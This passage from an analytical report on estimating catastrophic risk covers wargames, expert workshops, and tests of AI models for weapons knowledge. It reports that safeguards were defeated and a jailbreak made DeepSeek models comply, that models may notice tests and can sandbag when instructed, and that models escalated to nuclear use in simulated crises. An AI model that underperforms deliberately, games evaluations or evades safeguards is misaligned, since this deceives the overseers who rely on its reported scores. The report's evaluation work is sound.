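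The researchers compared games in which the nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons with games in which they also had low-yield ones. In the US debate at the time, supporters of low-yield warheads said that they would deter an enemy from using similar weapons, while opponents feared that a smaller bomb would be easier to use. Testing the opponents' claim requires comparing how often players used nuclear weapons of any yield, because players might use small weapons in place of large ones without using nuclear weapons more often.

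The overall rate of nuclear use in SIGNAL is weak evidence of how real governments would act, because its players are members of the public who lose nothing by destroying an imaginary city. The difference between the versions is more informative, since players in both have equally little at stake. But that difference might not apply to real leaders, who would be far more cautious and could react differently to the same weapons.

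### Experts and cyberattacks

Jacquelyn Schneider, who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, tried to keep the comparison while using more experienced players. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players, many with government, military or technical backgrounds. Each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a confrontation with another.

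The game had four versions, in which a team had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own, both or neither. Many strategists had worried especially about the weakness, because leaders who fear losing control of their weapons might decide to use them first.

Contrary to that fear, teams in the games that knew of a weakness in their own system did not rush to launch, although some gave commanders advance authority to fire or turned to automation, which could make an accidental launch more likely. Schneider and colleagues worried more about teams that had a way to hack the enemy. Confident that the hack would work, these teams planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, which could provoke the nuclear response they were trying to prevent.

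The evidence is weaker than the number of players suggests, because people on a team decide together and each team counts as one observation. At five to a team, 580 players make 116 teams, or 29 for each version, which is enough to detect only large differences. The researchers also call the design quasi-experimental. But the written plans show why teams acted as they did, which online games with anonymous players rarely do.

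### Plan A

In 2019, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security released Plan A, a four-minute animation of a war between Russia and NATO. People often mention it alongside wargames, but it has no players. The researchers wrote the sequence of events using real force postures, targets and estimates of casualties.

In one scenario, Russia fires a nuclear warning shot and NATO answers with a single strike. The two sides then attack each other's bases in Europe, then each other's nuclear forces, and finally each other's largest cities. The researchers estimated 34.1 million deaths and 57.4 million injuries within a few hours, not counting later deaths from fallout or climate effects.

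Plan A can show the effects of such a war if it followed this course. Because it assumes every escalation, it provides no evidence that leaders would follow that course. In the probability studies, specialists given the same crisis disagreed about which steps would come next.

### Language models as players

If language models can stand in for human players, researchers can run many games quickly. Two studies from 2024, both co-written by Schneider, tested how language models behave in this role. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run all eight countries in a fictional world. All five models escalated at times, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and the escalation was hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare, but were most common with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had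 not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

The other study, *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared national security experts with OpenAI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The 214 experts played in teams, and the models simulated such teams. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models differed from the experts on particular actions and were sensitive to how the researchers worded their instructions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made little difference, although real pacifists would presumably have made very different choices.

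Those models are long out of date. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model could announce one action and take another, choosing from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

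At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), but all-out strategic attacks were rare. No model gave in, however badly it was losing, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

The 21 games were not really independent, because three models met repeatedly under one set of rules. If they had been, 20 out of 21 would put the true rate between about 76 and nearly 100 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. More runs would narrow the range for these models in this game, but would not show how the models behave under other rules or how people behave. Payne had no human players in the same scenarios, so the study cannot show whether the models were more warlike than people would have been. An escalation ladder with many nuclear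 rungs may itself make nuclear use more likely, and the models were trained on a great deal of strategy and fiction in which crises end in war.

The results matter more directly for governments that might ask such models for advice in a crisis, because officials would need to know how the model itself behaves. The effect of the deadline suggests that calm behaviour in one set of tests is not enough reason to approve a model.

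### From a game to a crisis

The most serious weakness of exercises and wargames is the designer's influence. Dark Winter's organisers chose the infection rate, the stock of vaccine and when the story ended. An experiment reduces this problem, because the designer's choices are the same in every version, but doesn't remove it. If SIGNAL's rules made nuclear weapons unusually useful, players might respond to a low-yield option differently from real leaders. Publishing the rules helps, because critics can challenge them, as they did Dark Winter's infection rate, and another group can run the same game with a different figure.

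Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Some players may use a nuclear weapon to see what happens, while others, with colleagues watching, may be more careful than they would be in a real war. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of American Cold War wargames and found that senior players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though no one could die. This suggests that experts take such games seriously, and that results from students or anonymous internet users may not apply to experts.

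A few wargames can be checked against real crises. In September 1964 the Pentagon ran a wargame called SIGMA II, with senior officials among the players, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up the war in the South. The bombing campaign that the United States began the following March failed in much the same way. One success doesn't prove much, since the Pentagon ran many games and people remember the ones that came true. A fairer test would be to record in advance what each game implies about a real dispute, then count both hits and misses, as forecasting researchers do.

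## Expert workshops, horizon scans and national risk assessments

When there is nothing to measure, researchers often ask specialists which risks worry them. At a workshop, invited specialists discuss the risks and the hosts write up the discussion. A horizon scan adds rounds of anonymous scoring to shorten a long list of risks. A national risk assessment uses the same scales to compare hazards as different as volcanoes and nuclear war.

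Workshop organisers seldom go back to check specialists' predictions. Such a check is possible for the workshops that Livermore's Center for Global Security Research ran in 2000, which covered the threats that technology would bring between 2015 and 2020.

### Livermore's forecasts for 2020

The centre held five one-day workshops, on nuclear weapons and space, military technology, information technology, biotechnology, and "geo systems" such as weather and water supplies. Gilmartin, the project's leader, describes the method in a summary, *After Globalization* (2001). Participants listed their "worst nightmares", discussed the technologies that would make them possible and ranked them. The organisers kept participants from discussing responses, having found that people who start on solutions imagine fewer threats. Senior reviewers went over the results in December. The full report, also titled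 *After Globalization* (Center for Global Security Research, 2000), lists 45 threats and more than 60 technologies.

The table scores eight of the forecasts. They are not a random sample, and another scorer might choose others.

| Forecast in 2000 | What had happened by the end of 2020 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary would defeat the United States in a conventional war | None had | Right |
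| Drones would spread quickly and become more effective weapons | Islamic State had dropped explosives from small drones in Iraq | Right |
| Cyberattacks would be costly but would not threaten the US economy or government | The NotPetya attack of 2017 had cost companies about $10 billion, and no government had fallen | Right |
| A breakthrough to "cognitive computing" would come within two decades | GPT-3 could write fluent text, but models that could reason through hard problems came a few years later | Nearly right |
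| Defenders should be able to prevent or contain security breaches and disinformation | Hackers had taken 21.5 million people's records from a US agency, and Russia had run an online campaign during the 2016 election | Mostly wrong |
| The United States would be less likely to intervene abroad | It had invaded Afghanistan and Iraq | Wrong |
| Amateur "bio hacking" would "undoubtedly" take hold and be far more lethal than computer hacking | No known outbreak had come from amateurs | Wrong |
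| Nuclear use in a regional conflict was "maybe even likely" | There had been none | Wrong, if "likely" means more than half |

Participants predicted machines' capabilities more accurately than governments' actions. They expected other countries' improved missiles and sensors to make the United States wary of fighting abroad, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 led it into two long wars. The report had named Osama bin Laden as an example of a stateless enemy and mentioned civilian aircraft as a possible means of attack. But both appeared in long lists that also included silicon-eating bacteria, and the report did not mark them as more urgent. Gilmartin wrote the summary for a conference in Sicily held three weeks before the attacks.

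Some of the forecasts are too vague to score. One participant said that "whatever you can imagine for information technology will happen", which no event could ever refute. The forecast of regional nuclear use describes it as "certainly possible, and maybe even likely". A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is

(p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the participants meant 5 per cent, they score an excellent 0.0025. If they meant 60 per cent, they score 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by saying 50 per cent to everything.

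The choice of participants may also have affected the results. Those at the information technology workshop came from three national laboratories, the armed services, the Pentagon's research agency and the intelligence agencies. The Center for Global Security Research lists nobody from an internet company among them. Participants did foresee faked images and attempts to corrupt elections, but they mostly pictured lies aimed at commanders and financial markets, where people have to act before they can check what they are told. The 21 senior reviewers included George Shultz, a former secretary of state, but also Livermore's director and two of its former directors.

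### Threats that did not appear

In July 2016 the Livermore centre held a workshop on threats that experts had predicted for years but that had not done the expected damage. Its title, "Dogs That Haven't Barked", refers to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a watchdog's silence is the clue. Participants focused on biotechnology and portable anti-aircraft missiles, according to the Center for Global Security Research.

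C. Wes Spain drew on the workshop for a chapter in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic Latency Red White Blue* (2019). Since 1975, portable missiles had hit 40 civilian aircraft, about 28 of which crashed, and more than 800 people had died. Spain found only two cases since the Second World War in which terrorists or other private attackers had succeeded in harming civilians with germs. These were the anthrax letters of 2001 and a cult's 1984 attack in Oregon, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

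Spain's main explanation is that the warnings are biased. Officials can always find a reason why a warning did not come true, but they get the blame if they fail to warn of a real attack. Analysts who study a new technology tend to assume that somebody wants to misuse it and that everything will work as well as possible. Analysts in the intelligence agencies win promotion by getting reports to senior officials, who have little time for mundane findings. Specialists in a technology may also know little about the people who might use it. A panel of business experts had made a similar point at Livermore that January, suggesting that knowing the people may matter more than deep knowledge of the technology (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Strategic latency and warning*).

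All this explains the large number of warnings better than the small number of attacks. To explain why attacks are rare, Spain looks at motives and skills. A group that wants to shoot down an airliner must prefer this to planting a bomb, trust the weapon, train people to use it and get them to the right place with a missile that works. Aum Shinrikyo failed in all ten of its attempts with biological weapons. Spain accepts that governments have also made attacks harder, particularly those with missiles, but does not think this can explain the whole gap between warnings and attacks. The number of attacks cannot be used to test this, because it is zero both when the police stop an attack and when nobody wanted to carry one out. Speakers at a workshop on rare events, which the National Academies ran for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, discussed how sparse data can hide correlations or produce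 illusory ones.

Ten years later the question was still open. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a Livermore workshop that March, says that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation" and that technical barriers "seem low". Yet the same summary reports an explanation from the panel on terrorism. Participants thought that groups able to make biological weapons prefer explosives, which are dramatic and easy to claim credit for, and that apocalyptic groups might want biological weapons but are too small to make them. They also expected the work to remain too difficult for individuals and small groups, even with AI. These participants evidently did not think the barriers were low, but the summary's list of main points omits their view.

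Workshop conclusions also change with the news. The Center for Global Security Research's *Rethinking U.S. Biosecurity Strategy for the Decade Ahead* reports that current events "weighed heavily" on the participants at an online meeting in October 2020. Buchanan and colleagues write that the combination of AI and biology was a "boutique issue" in 2024 and "center stage" in 2026. They also report that pessimists dominated the earlier debate and that optimists had since gained more of a hearing. The technology had changed in those two years, but nobody recorded how much of the shift came from new evidence and how much from different participants.

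Some workshop organisers do not seek agreement among participants. *A Summary of Workshop Discussions* (Singh, Parthemore and Weber, 2019) describes a meeting that Sandia and a think tank held about making biological weapons obsolete. The organisers used the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Officials can speak more freely under this rule, and participants disagreed about whether good defences alone would deter an attack. But the summary attributes the view that they would only to "some participants", so readers cannot tell how many people held it or what their backgrounds were.

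### Scoring in rounds

Horizon scans address part of this problem by making participants give numerical scores. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and their colleagues published scans of bioengineering in 2017 and 2020. Participants submitted issues they thought deserved more attention, then each scored the whole list in private. The organisers used the scores to pick a shortlist, which the group researched, debated at a meeting and scored again in private. The 2017 scan narrowed 70 issues to 20. The 2020 scan also ended with 20 and had 38 participants from a wider range of countries.

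Private scoring makes it easier for a junior biologist to disagree with a famous one, and the second round allows people to change their minds without embarrassment. It cannot remove assumptions that everyone shares. Suppose each participant's score for an issue is off by a typical amount σ, and the errors of any two participants have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n scores is then

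σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With 38 participants and a correlation of 0.3 between their estimates, the variance of their average estimate is about 0.32σ², roughly the same as for three independent people. Doubling the number of participants would barely reduce the variance, but inviting people with different training might lower the correlation.

The scans are also easy to misread as rankings of danger. The 2017 group looked for issues that were emerging, could have global effects and were little known outside the field, so a serious but familiar threat would have scored badly. One of its 20 issues was platform technologies for responding to new pandemics, and within four years companies had used such platforms to make COVID-19 vaccines. The group chose that subject well, but it gave no probabilities, so nobody can say how good its forecast was.

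Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory has run the Spiez CONVERGENCE meetings since 2014. Chemists and biologists present new work to arms control specialists, who consider what it means for the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, but the participants do not score anything.

Before the 2021 meeting, the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to design drugs, to speak about possible misuse. Its scientists had not given the subject much thought, so they tested their own software, which they would probably not have done without the invitation. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The company made none of them, and designing a toxic molecule is far from producing a weapon. But the scientists published a warning in 2022 that drug designers and governments took seriously.

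### Comparing hazards side by side

In December 2022 the United States enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence law. The Act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks that could set back civilisation worldwide. RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024. It covers six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI.

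RAND's researchers reviewed published research on each hazard's likelihood and consequences, how the risk might change over the next decade, and how good the evidence was. The consequences included deaths and damage to ecosystems and social order. The researchers concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably grow further because of hazards that people influence; the danger from supervolcanoes is much the same as it has always been.

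The experts treated AI mainly as something that could make other catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, more likely. They also considered whether it could destabilise governments and economies, or leave people with little control over their own future. They had no historical record from which to calculate how likely any of this was.

Comparing the six hazards helps identify neglected ones, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date eruptions, while the case for an AI catastrophe rests on argument and on tests of systems that companies soon replace. Ranking all six by a single score makes the weak estimates look as reliable as the strong ones.

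Britain's national risk register shows what such comparisons can miss. It gives each hazard a score for likelihood and another for impact, based on one bad but plausible scenario. In the 2017 edition, officials ranked pandemic flu among the gravest risks, but expected an outbreak of some other new disease to kill at most about 100 people. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The official inquiry found in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

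The American law requires an assessment, a plan to keep civilians safe and supplied after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test the plan. A new assessment is due only every ten years, which may be often enough for supervolcanoes but is far too slow for AI. RAND returned to the subject in 2025, when three of its researchers examined whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but thought it would be extremely difficult unless an AI system set out to do it.

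### A warning from Los Alamos

In September 2018, participants in a workshop at the Livermore weapons laboratory considered whether AI would force a change in nuclear deterrence by the end of the next decade (Loss, *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*, 2018). *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, argues that America's present defence plans cannot preserve its security.

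According to one account, defence planners rely on the United States building weapons fast enough to keep up with the science available to its rivals, as it has so far. But AI is speeding up that science, and American weapons take years to build. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

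Their evidence is a set of comparisons between recent AI results and earlier trends. One AI weather model runs about 45,000 times faster than conventional ones. If computers double in speed every 18 months, better hardware alone would have taken

1.5 × log₂(45,000) ≈ 23 years

to achieve the same gain. Another AI system found nearly 400,000 new stable materials when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, so it did the equivalent of 160 years' work.

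These results show that AI can prove a forecast wrong, but they are weaker evidence about weapons. The weather model learned from decades of global weather records, and no such records exist for a weapon that nobody has built. The new materials were mostly predictions, and two chemists who examined them in 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, found little evidence that any were new, credible and useful.

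Generous and colleagues have a better argument about cost. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might take a year and perhaps $1 million to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents each, the AI's ideas are better value if they are more than about one three-millionth as likely to work. This holds only if testing them is cheap, as it is in code-breaking but not in missile design, where a test costs the same whoever designed the missile.

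The authors also have an interest in the conclusion. Generous works in the Los Alamos National Security AI Office, which helped pay for the paper. The paper recommends an "AI Factory for Defense Science", with enough computing power to run large numbers of AI agents, and a new organisation within the laboratories to develop ways of working with AI. Both would probably bring Los Alamos money and staff.

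They admit that, as far as they knew in late 2025, AI had not produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. But they argue that other countries would hide one, and that the laboratories cannot know what is possible without trying. By that reasoning, the factory is needed whether or not there is any evidence of a threat. They also cite nothing to support their "reasonable guess" that adversaries are using AI, or soon will be, to generate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week.

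Spain's chapter describes this kind of warning, which is safer to give than to withhold. The warning may still be right, and some of the recommendations, such as international agreements on attacks against AI infrastructure, would not increase the laboratories' budgets. Los Alamos could test the central claim before anyone builds the factory. Its archives contain weapons problems that its scientists solved in secret, so the answers should not be in any commercial model's training data. If AI agents on a closed network solved many of these problems quickly and cheaply, the case for the factory would be much stronger.

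## Tests of what AI models know about weapons

Governments test AI models for weapons knowledge because a chatbot can give anyone advice that once required a specialist. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific had assessed the flu experiments for the US government, took a sealed container of test tubes into the White House complex. The tubes held the ingredients of a pandemic agent, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026). The demonstration impressed officials, but it was weak evidence because Casagrande is an expert who can tell good advice from bad and might have found much the same information in a library. Evaluators now try to measure a model's knowledge and compare it with people's.

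### Why nuclear tests need the laboratories

Much of the biology that worries governments is in open journals, so a company can hire virologists to write questions and mark a model's answers. But the design of nuclear weapons is secret by law, and a company without security clearances and approved sites cannot lawfully hold the information it would need to mark answers about it. A warhead designer could reveal a secret just by telling the company whether an answer was right.

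In April 2024 the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning that experts probed the model for dangerous behaviour or weaknesses. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The questions and answers are secret, so the main public clue to the results is that Anthropic and the NNSA went on to build a safeguard.

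Companies also lack intelligence on what hostile states and terrorist groups are trying to do, and governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. Hersman, a former head of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson want security-cleared staff from both to work together.

### From a threat to a threshold

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of who might misuse an AI model and for what. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and a consultancy, focuses on people with a little scientific training who plan attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. For biology, a little training meant at least one university-level course but no finished degree in the field. Evaluating misuse by a state weapons programme would require a different test, because advice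 that greatly helps someone with so little training may be useless to the programme's trained staff.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should describe the attacker before they test a model, using six attributes, including money, time and prior knowledge. Hersman and Nelson criticize companies for concentrating on a lone attacker with a virus. Making a chemical weapon involves different steps, so a model's score on a virology test is a poor guide to what it knows about nerve agents.

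Evaluators then write questions about the points where such a person would get stuck. They usually keep the questions private, because a model trained on the answers would score well without being any more useful. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

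Evaluators compare models' scores with those of specialists who answer the same questions. AISI's experts, most of them with doctorates, scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. The questions were meant to be difficult, and nobody knows all of either subject. A model that scores higher can answer more of the questions than a typical specialist, but may be much worse at running an experiment.

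AISI uses other language models to grade open-ended answers, and is still working out how to check these graders. When a model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure, the graders score them from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI had some of the instructions tested in a laboratory to check the scores.

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold and decide how to handle the model. Many AI companies have promised in published policies to apply stricter safeguards, or restrict release, if a model reaches a stated level of ability. A company that sets the level after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just above the model's score.

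Chance matters too. Suppose that the threshold is the experts' 38 per cent and a model gets 42 per cent of 280 questions right. The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 280) ≈ 0.058

The model's true rate on questions of this kind could be anywhere from 36 to 48 per cent, so the test can't show whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### Question sets and red teams

Automated question sets are easy to repeat. AISI normally runs each task ten times for every model, and can compare models released years apart. But a question set covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

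Red-teamers can press a model on a vague answer, change direction and find dangers nobody had listed. Their results depend on their skill and time, so a different team might find something else. A team that gets no dangerous answer may only have run out of time. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that widely used public chatbots produced workable attack plans in the auditors' tests.

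Refusals can also hide a model's knowledge. A model that declines every question scores zero, but someone who gets past the refusals can still extract that knowledge. AI companies therefore often give versions with reduced or no safeguards to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, adds that specialists from across the government can take part and that some of the testing is classified.

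AISI tests the safeguards separately. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. That is progress, but by December 2025 AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

### The nuclear classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about building nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list in a form it could share with the company's staff. Anthropic used it to make a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

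Testing the classifier on real conversations would have exposed users' data, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked the labels. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall. It classed the other 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts as benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

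These figures reveal the mix of prompts in the test. If *h* is the share that were harmful, then

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

Only about 80 of the 300 prompts would have been harmless. By the 3/N rule, no false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7 per cent.

That would be a good result if most conversations were harmful, as in the test. In real use hardly any are. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95 of them. If *f* is the rate of false alarms, the share of flagged conversations that are really harmful is

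95 / (95 + 9,999,900 × f)

| False alarms per harmless conversation | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 per cent | 370,000 | 0.03 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 10,000 | 0.9 per cent |
| 0.001 per cent | 100 | 49 per cent |

The top row is almost certainly too pessimistic. Most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear technology, and a classifier should clear a cake recipe more easily than a question about reactor fuel. Even so, at one false alarm per thousand conversations, staff would read about a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

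Anthropic had this problem when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations as a group, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. If a second check of this kind cleared 99 per cent of the 10,000 false alarms in the table and kept all 95 harmful conversations, staff would have 195 conversations to read, about half of them harmful.

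The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than its results on artificial prompts, but Anthropic's account gives no error rates for real conversations.

The 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that got through is hard to interpret as well, because an adaptive adversary would try again. If every attempt had an independent 5.2 per cent chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one in ten would do so is

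1 − 0.948¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

But most of the other attempts would raise an alarm, so a company that looks at a user's whole record should do much better than the single-prompt figure suggests.

### Scores in biology

The best-known public test of dangerous biological knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025 by the non-profit SecureBio and its partners. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virus laboratories, and specialists wrote them to be hard to answer with a web search. Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas of expertise, while the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 per cent, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

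The margin of error on 322 questions is about five percentage points, so the gap is too large to be due to luck. The table compares this gap with AISI's results, using model scores calculated from how far AISI said the models exceeded the experts.

| Test | Experts | Best model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1 per cent | 43.8 per cent |
| AISI, general biology | 38 per cent | About 61 per cent |
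| AISI, solving problems in biology experiments | 44 per cent | About 84 per cent |

These scores are already out of date. AISI also found that models did less well at designing pieces of DNA. In 2025 they could find the component sequences in online databases but often failed to put them together in the right order. In mid-2025 models first outscored specialists on questions that included photographs of laboratory work.

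Because results vary so much from test to test, RAND's *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several biology question sets. Results depend as much on the expert baseline as on the questions. In August 2025 OpenAI tested models on solving laboratory problems and on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. According to Zhang, the best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, a much smaller gap than on the virology test.

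*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examines the advice chatbots gave beginners in a 2025 laboratory trial. It found that the chatbots had often been wrong and that models from 2026 answered more accurately.

Some developers of specialised biological software publish only part of how it works, to limit misuse or protect their business. AISI has also started to test whether AI can reconstruct such programs from the published part. Its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Withholding the rest protects developers less if agents succeed more often.

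The tests become less informative as scores rise. When models did worse than beginners with a textbook, their low scores were a fairly good reason to think them harmless. Scores above those of specialists remove that reason, but they don't prove that anyone could make a weapon with a model's help. A test on which every new model gets 95 per cent also cannot distinguish a slightly better model from a far more dangerous one. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected that it might soon be impossible to rule out the next level of danger with its existing methods.

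### Tests of hacking

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically than biological attacks because real cyberattacks also take place on computers. Evaluators can give a model a practice network and see whether it breaks in.

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which a person with less than a year's experience could do. By late 2025 they completed half, and one model had finished a task that would normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. The length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

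Progress has since sped up, with the doubling time falling to a few months. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, performed about as well on AISI's cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards on the best closed models therefore give defenders perhaps half a year to prepare before similar abilities are available without safeguards.

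Scores on these tests can be too low or too high. AISI raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points just by improving its instructions and tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of a model than a hurried evaluator does. Scores can be too high because a practice network usually has no security staff trying to remove an intruder.

CAISI has published fewer results. In December 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges and the best earlier model 35 per cent. The difference of four challenges could easily be chance. In its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, evaluators used a common method of getting round refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American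 models. This test did not measure whether the answers would have worked.

### Models that notice the test

AISI says that models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. Its evaluators have also confirmed that a model instructed to underperform on dangerous questions can do so subtly, without doing worse on harmless ones. As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying this without being instructed to.

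Evaluators mainly detect deliberate underperformance by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, or by looking for signs of deception in its internal activity. The second method worked well on small models, but both became less accurate when AISI tried them on a larger model with a more complicated task. Genuine mistakes on a hard problem look much like deliberate underperformance.

A model can deliberately score below its ability but not above it, so a high score on 280 difficult questions remains good evidence of knowledge. A low score is good evidence of ignorance only if the model was answering as well as it could.

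### Results behind closed doors

In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. A presidential order that month had set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, which critics fear could soften its findings.

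In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading AI models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

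There are good reasons to keep the questions secret, particularly the nuclear ones, and a list of what each model gets right could help an attacker choose which one to use. But these reasons don't justify withholding everything. AISI keeps its dangerous tasks secret and leaves many models unnamed, but publishes the size of its question sets, the experts' scores and the trend. Outsiders can't repeat its tests, but they can see what it measured and argue about whether it measured the right thing. When a result is wholly classified, they have to take the government's word for it, as they do with the laboratories' warhead assessments.

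### From answers to action

Chan and colleagues warn that a good score on the virology test does not show that a model could help someone through a whole experiment. A beginner has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and follow a good one by hand. If an experiment has ten steps and a beginner with AI advice gets each right 80 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is about 11 per cent.

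Scientists disagree about how much protection this gives. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. People can also repeat a failed step, which the calculation above leaves out. Machines may take over some of the handiwork. In three experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following computer scripts that an OpenAI model had written.

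The disagreement is about what people do with the answers, so no question set can settle it. To test that, researchers have to put beginners in a laboratory, give some of them a chatbot and compare how often each group succeeds.

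## Trials of whether AI helps people do laboratory work

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and everyone attempts the same task. Both groups have the internet because an attacker would have it anyway. Random assignment tends to spread skilful people across both groups, so a large enough difference in success is probably due to the chatbot. Researchers call that difference uplift.

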